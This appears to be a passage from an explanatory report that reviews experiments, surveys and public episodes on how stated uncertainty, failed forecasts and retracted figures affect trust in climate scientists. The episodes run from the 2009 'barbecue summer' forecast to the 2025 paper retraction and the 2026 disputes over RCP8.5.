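Rode and Fischbeck recommend making smaller forecasts more often, with stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how accurate the forecasters are. Climate scientists already do this for global temperature every January. Their forecasts were notably too low for 2023, somewhat too low for 2024, and close for 2025. Hausfather predicted about 1.4°C for 2026, which now looks about 0.1°C too low.

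## What uncertainty, failed numbers and withdrawn numbers do to trust

Rode and Fischbeck want forecasters to state their uncertainty and make forecasts that people can check. Forecasters could lose trust by doing so, because people might take a range as a sign of ignorance, or stop listening after a forecast fails. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, though mostly on topics other than climate.

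### Does stating a range cost trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw a single number. Others saw the number with a range, or with a sentence explaining that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

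On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it stood alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could have arisen by chance. The sentence lowered trust by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect by the standards of such experiments. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

The sentence may have done more damage because it did not say how far off the figure could be. Readers could see from the range for unemployment that the figure might be wrong by about 5% in either direction, but they had to guess what "somewhat higher or lower" meant. Participants did see the number as much more uncertain when they read the sentence than when they read the range.

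Combining the four online experiments gives a more precise estimate:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03 (no reliable effect) |
| A sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, participants did not see the number as more or less certain. Each person saw only one range, so they had nothing to compare it with.

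The pattern also held in the fourth experiment, which used a sample of the British population and a fictitious news article about migration, a politically contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, which makes this result more convincing than one found by searching the data afterwards.

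The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. The site showed readers one of three versions of an article on unemployment at random, and 1,531 answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The people who chose to answer may not have been typical, but they were reading real news.

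All these numbers described the past or present, and people might judge a forecast differently. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics, beginning with an international survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. The effect was similarly small for forecasts.

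### Ranges in climate projections

Two research teams ran experiments with climate projections, and both found that giving a range can raise trust. *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2016) reports two experiments, one with 784 readers of a weather blog in the north-western United States and another with 806 people from an online site for paid tasks. Participants read that by a certain year the world would be 3°F warmer, and the sea six inches higher, than the 20th-century average. Half of them also saw ranges with a 90% chance of being right, from 2°F to 4°F and from three to nine inches.

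People who saw the ranges trusted the projections slightly more. On a six-point scale, trust in the temperature projection was 3.82 with the range and 3.62 without it among the blog's readers, and 3.66 and 3.47 in the other group. The increases for sea level were similar. All four effects were between 0.14 and 0.19 standard deviations, about as small as the loss of trust in the number in the British experiments. In the second experiment, the range did not affect how concerned people were.

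The second sample originally had 1,015 people. Joslyn and LeClerc removed about a fifth of them for extreme or contradictory answers, so the small effect may depend partly on the rules for excluding people.

A range might raise trust because people already expect uncertainty. In the first experiment, the target year varied from 2015 to 2100, and participants gave wider ranges for later years whether or not they had been shown a range. A range is also more likely than a single number to include the figure the reader already had in mind.

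The other test used a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. The psychologist Lauren Howe and four colleagues gave everyone a projection that the sea would rise about four feet in the next 100 years. Some people also read that it could rise by as much as seven feet. Others read both that worst case and a best case of one foot.

Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that giving the best and worst cases along with the prediction of four feet raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving the prediction alone. Adding only the worst case did not reliably raise that share. An "up to" headline therefore leaves out the best case, which seems to be necessary for the increase in trust.

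Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the impacts worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than for the single number. The results did not depend on education or political party. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* concludes that too much uncertainty backfires.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The passage about storms was also longer and more alarming than the plain projection, so people may have reacted to its length or tone rather than to the missing limits. But the conclusion does fit the British result, in which people minded a vague sentence more than a range.

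If Howe is right, scientists may lose readers' trust when they disclose uncertainties they cannot quantify. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections, for example, came with a statement that nobody could put an upper bound on faster ice flow. But leaving that statement out would have misled readers about the risk.

### When an unlikely event happens

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance should expect it to happen one time in five. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether people still trust the forecaster after the event happens.

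In their first experiment, 291 people read that a volcanologist had estimated the chance of lava reaching a certain distance from an erupting volcano. The estimate was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or one of these with the other in brackets. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, learned that the lava had gone beyond that distance, and rated the volcanologist again.

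Credibility fell in every group, most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood". The order also mattered when the forecast contained both the word and the number. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone, while "20% likelihood (unlikely)" did not. Budescu's proposal to print numbers beside the IPCC's likelihood words may therefore protect credibility better if the number comes first.

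The next two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, replaced the volcano with a flood or a forest fire. Forecasters who gave a range of 10% to 30% kept as much credibility as those who gave a single figure of 20%, and narrowing the range to 15% to 25% made no reliable difference. A forecaster can therefore admit uncertainty about the probability without losing more credibility if the event occurs.

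The format changed people's opinions of the forecaster but not their decisions. In the volcano experiment, participants were about equally willing to evacuate a city after reading the same forecast again. In the second experiment, using a word instead of a number had no reliable effect on what participants would pay for insurance.

Jenkins and colleagues repeated the volcano result with another 300 people. It also appeared in a later experiment with 258 Americans and Canadians, in which a financial adviser said that a share price was unlikely to rise substantially. When the price rose anyway, an adviser who had said "about a 20% chance" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When the price fell, which fit the forecast, the adviser who had said "unlikely" had more credibility, by 0.80 standard deviations.

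A forecaster who cares only about reputation might therefore prefer the word "unlikely" to a number. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says "unlikely" gains about 0.80 four times out of five and loses about 0.96 once, for an average gain of roughly 0.45. This rough calculation treats each forecast as separate and assumes that people forgive a failure as easily as they reward a success. It also ignores whether people understood the forecast, and being understood is a better reason to use numbers.

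Numbers offered no protection when an event that forecasters expected did not happen. In the investment experiment, "about a 70% chance" did only as well as "likely", whether the forecast succeeded or failed. An earlier experiment by Jenkins and colleagues also found no difference when a likely event did not occur. Many of the failed climate predictions that people remember are warnings of events that didn't happen.

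### False alarms

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) examined repeated warnings. They recruited psychology students at the University of Washington and analysed the results of 354. Each student managed a town's roads through 60 winter nights with advice from a computer program, deciding every evening whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature dropped to freezing.

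By the planner's logic, salting pays when the chance of frost is above 20%, since $1,000 is a fifth of $5,000. The researchers varied the probability at which the program recommended salt, which changed how often it raised a false alarm. Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program recommended salt when the chance of frost was at least | Share of warnings that were false alarms | Frosts without a warning | Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 6 |
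|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

As false alarms became rarer, trust rose by less and less, and the program missed more frosts. At the 40% setting, it failed to warn of 11 of the 18 frosts, and the students followed its advice less than they did at 20% or 30%.

Students who also saw the probability of frost beside the advice had an average trust of 2.74, compared with 2.49 for those who saw only the advice, and they made better decisions. When the researchers compared the 20% and 30% settings without probabilities, they found no reliable difference in trust. Telling people the odds therefore seems a better remedy for false alarms than waiting to warn them until danger is more certain.

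In an earlier version of the task, some students got a run of inaccurate forecasts first and more accurate ones later. Their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a few bad early forecasts could do lasting damage to trust.

The students made sixty quick decisions about imaginary roads, a task very different from climate policy. They learned immediately whether each warning had been right, whereas someone who reads a projection for 2100 never will. Every setting also produced more false alarms than correct warnings, so the experiment did not test a forecaster who is usually right. A press release on InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), nevertheless said that "the public" was more likely to trust and obey warnings that included probabilities.

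The experiments differ in how often researchers have repeated them and how close they come to climate projections:

| Finding | Subjects tested | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range costs the source little or no trust | mainly unemployment, migration and COVID-19; one text on past warming | yes, in several experiments |
| A range slightly raises trust in a projection | future warming and sea level | yes, by two research teams in the United States |
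| Adding an uncertainty without limits lowers trust | future sea level | one survey |
| If an "unlikely" event occurs, "20%" costs less credibility | volcano, flood, fire, share prices | yes, including by other researchers |
| More false alarms mean less trust | frost on roads | one experiment with students |

Only the two findings about ranges in projections and limitless uncertainty come from studies of future climate, and neither study included a forecast that failed. The experiments that included failed forecasts were about other topics. Evidence about failed climate numbers therefore has to come from public episodes, where nobody controlled what else people heard.

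### The "barbecue summer" of 2009

On 30 April 2009 the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, announced that the country was "odds-on for a barbecue summer". The slogan was based on a 65% chance that the summer would be warmer than average with no more than average rain. The summer as a whole was slightly warmer than average, but July was very wet, and few people judge a forecast like that by the mean temperature.

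A 65% forecast should fail about one time in three, so one wet July was weak evidence that the method was bad. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 27% chance of getting three such forecasts right in a row. The slogan obscured the risk of failure because, although "odds-on" means a chance above 50%, newspapers repeated only "barbecue summer".

The next winter was Britain's coldest in about 30 years, though the forecast had favoured a mild one. In March 2010 the Met Office stopped publishing seasonal forecasts for the general public and offered a monthly outlook instead. It kept producing longer outlooks for emergency planners, who were more likely to use the probabilities as intended.

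The decision shows that the failures made the forecasts less useful to the Met Office, but it doesn't measure how much trust the public lost, or whether people then doubted projections for 2100. The Met Office said its research had found a preference for monthly outlooks, but that doesn't measure trust either.

The laboratory results suggest that publishing "65%" in the headline might not have helped, because numbers gave no more protection than the word "likely" when a likely event failed to occur. But those experiments did not compare numbers with a slogan that people could remember without any probability.

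### The 2035 glacier date and the hacked emails

In 2007 the IPCC wrote in the second volume of its Fourth Assessment Report that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The date had no support in the scientific literature. It came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in *New Scientist* based on an interview with a glaciologist. The IPCC expressed regret on 20 January 2010.

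This error was more serious than the Met Office's wet July. A forecaster can give an honest 65% probability and still be unlucky, but the IPCC had attached strong language to a number that its own review should have removed. However, the error appeared in only one paragraph of a volume of nearly 1,000 pages, and the summary for policymakers did not include it.

Two months earlier, someone had published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed that the scientists had manipulated data. Several inquiries found no fabrication but criticised the scientists for being too unwilling to share data. News reports soon combined the two stories.

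Surveys did record a fall in trust. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and his colleagues compared national surveys of Americans taken before and after the emails appeared. Between autumn 2008 and the turn of 2010, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013) concluded that the emails had contributed to both declines. Trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on climate change.

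The glacier date explains little of the American decline, because the later survey ended in early January, before the IPCC acknowledged the error. The emails concerned scientists' conduct, not a failed forecast. Leiserowitz and his colleagues also considered other causes, including the recession, a new Democratic president and Congress, less news coverage of climate change, and unusual weather. All of these changed over the same period, so a comparison of two surveys can't fully separate their effects.

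In Britain, a BBC poll taken after both stories, in February 2010, found that 75% of adults thought global warming was happening, down from 83% in November. It also followed the cold winter, which might have changed people's minds even if the IPCC had never printed the date. In the United States, belief had begun to recover by June 2010, reaching 61%.

### The 19% income loss

The number that spread most widely in finance came from economics. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They calculated that, regardless of future emissions, average income worldwide would be 19% lower within 26 years than it would be without further climate change. The likely range was 11% to 29%.

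The "19% loss" compared future incomes with those in a hypothetical richer world, so incomes could still grow, but it was easy to misread as a fall from present incomes. Seven months later, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the research in the scenarios that banks consult when testing how they would cope with climate change.

The economists Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang then showed that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had a large influence on the study's results. Leaving Uzbekistan out reduced the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions from 62% to 23%. Another researcher, Christof Schötz, argued that the study had understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar economic fortunes and so are not independent evidence.

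The authors corrected the data and changed their method. These changes were too large for an ordinary correction, so *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

| | Original, 2024 | Authors' revision |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |

The headline number barely moved, but the bottom of the range fell by almost half and the range became about 40% wider. Someone who had seen only "19%" could reasonably wonder why the journal withdrew the paper over two percentage points, and the change in the range makes the reason clearer. The similar central estimates also don't establish that the original result was reliable, because the revision changed the method as well as the data, and the result for 2100 had proved very sensitive to a single country.

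People can read a retraction as a failure of peer review or as evidence that science corrects itself, and which they choose probably depends on what they already think of climate scientists. The mistake was in a damage estimate and did not affect projections of temperature, but readers can't learn that from the words "climate study retracted". The central banks had a more practical problem, because they had built a number into their scenarios before other researchers had finished checking it.

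### RCP8.5 and the US government

The US government turned criticism of RCP8.5 into policy in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, pointing to the scenario's improbable coal use and to scientists' own warnings against presenting it as likely. It also gave falling public confidence in scientists as one of its reasons.

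The order's scientific criticism of RCP8.5 was largely fair, and climate researchers had made it first. But the order did not establish that RCP8.5 had caused the loss of confidence in scientists. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Arguments over masks, school closures and vaccines dominated that period.

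After the scenario designers dropped their highest path in 2026, Trump posted on 16 May that experts had admitted their projections "were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, Yandell (2026) called this misleading. The revision was regularly scheduled and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

The post and the reply disagree partly about what a projection is. A projection based on RCP8.5 doesn't fail just because people emit less than the scenario assumes. But researchers and officials who called the scenario "business as usual" were in effect predicting those emissions, and that prediction looks wrong. A correction that explains only why the projection hasn't failed will not convince someone who remembers the prediction.

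The government went further on 25 August, when the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed an amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, published in 2023. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) only hosted the document on its website (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*).

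The notice said that the assessment's high-emission scenarios "should not be used to frame expected, likely, central, or business-as-usual conditions", according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*. In *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real World Policy*, a defender of the amendment told the conservative news site The Daily Wire that these scenarios had begun as stress tests for models, and that people had gradually come to treat them as expected futures. He said that many of the assessment's chapters relied on them, and that policymakers could not make good decisions from an implausible scenario.

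Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agreed that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not central scenarios but asked the government to withdraw the amendment entirely. Kopp, one of the organisers of the scientists' reply to the Department of Energy's report, pointed out that the assessment already labelled these scenarios "Very High" and RCP4.5 "Intermediate". The National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) had praised those labels as better reflecting how likely the scenarios were, but had asked for them to be used more consistently after the introductory chapters. That request gives some support to the complaint that readers could lose sight of the labels.

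Kopp's main objection was that an outcome can matter to policy without being likely. Engineers design flood defences for events they don't expect. He also noted that the assessment describes impacts at 1.5°C, 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming, and that even 4°C is close to the top of the range for current policies. Simulations with very high emissions help scientists study a world 4°C warmer because more of the models reach that level of warming.

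He supported his argument with probabilities, which the scenario designers have declined to provide. The projections came from the research institute Resources for the Future and allow for changes in policy. They give a median forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1.

| Forcing in 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 8.5 watts per square metre, the level in RCP8.5 | 0.5% |
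| Below 2.6 watts per square metre, the level in RCP2.6 | 1% |

By these figures, both ends of the assessment's range are unlikely. The lowest scenario reaches only 1.9 watts, and Kopp considers it even less likely than the highest. Pacenza and colleagues, who write for a group that monitors federal environmental information and opposes the amendment, say it adds no caveat to the projections with very low emissions. If the amendment were only about plausibility, it would add a caveat to both the highest and lowest scenarios.

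The procedure also drew objections. *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026) reported doubts about whether the amendment complied with the rules for influential government science. Kopp wanted the question settled in the next assessment, with outside review. But the government had halted work on that assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it. A draft plan labelled CWG, the initials of the Department of Energy's Climate Working Group, proposed that a reformed assessment should "reject implausible or outlier scenarios". If officials applied that literally, they could also exclude the unlikely outcomes that planners of dams and nuclear sites need to know about.

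Comments on the amendment closed on 9 September. The dispute is a poor test of how the public reacts to a withdrawn number, because most people heard about the scenario's retirement together with a politician's verdict on it. A later change in their trust could be a response to either.

### Trust by party and country

Surveys do not show a general collapse of trust in scientists. In January 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. In a companion paper later that year, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues reported that people trusted climate scientists somewhat less than scientists in general.

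People on the right trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but in many countries political views made little difference, and in some the right trusted scientists more. This pattern would be harder to explain if failed projections were the main cause of distrust, because the IPCC publishes the same numbers everywhere. Differences in news coverage and in what politicians say about the numbers are a more plausible explanation, but the survey did not test it.

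Americans' confidence in scientists now differs widely by party. Pew found in October 2024 that 76% of U.S. adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The share was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. The question covered all scientists, not only those who study the climate.

These surveys predate the retraction of the income study, the executive order and the end of RCP8.5, so they can't show whether trust has changed since. The 68-country team collected its answers in 2022 and 2023, and Pew asked its question in 2024. The results do provide a baseline for measuring the effect of those events.

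None of these experiments and surveys separates the effect of a failed climate headline from the effect of politics. The experiments on failed forecasts could identify causes because they randomly assigned what people read, but the forecasts were about volcanoes, shares and icy roads. The surveys of 2009 and 2010 were about the climate, but the emails, the recession and a change of government all came at the same time. The Yale team came closest by asking about the emails directly, but the loss of trust it found was concentrated among people whose politics already inclined them to doubt climate scientists.
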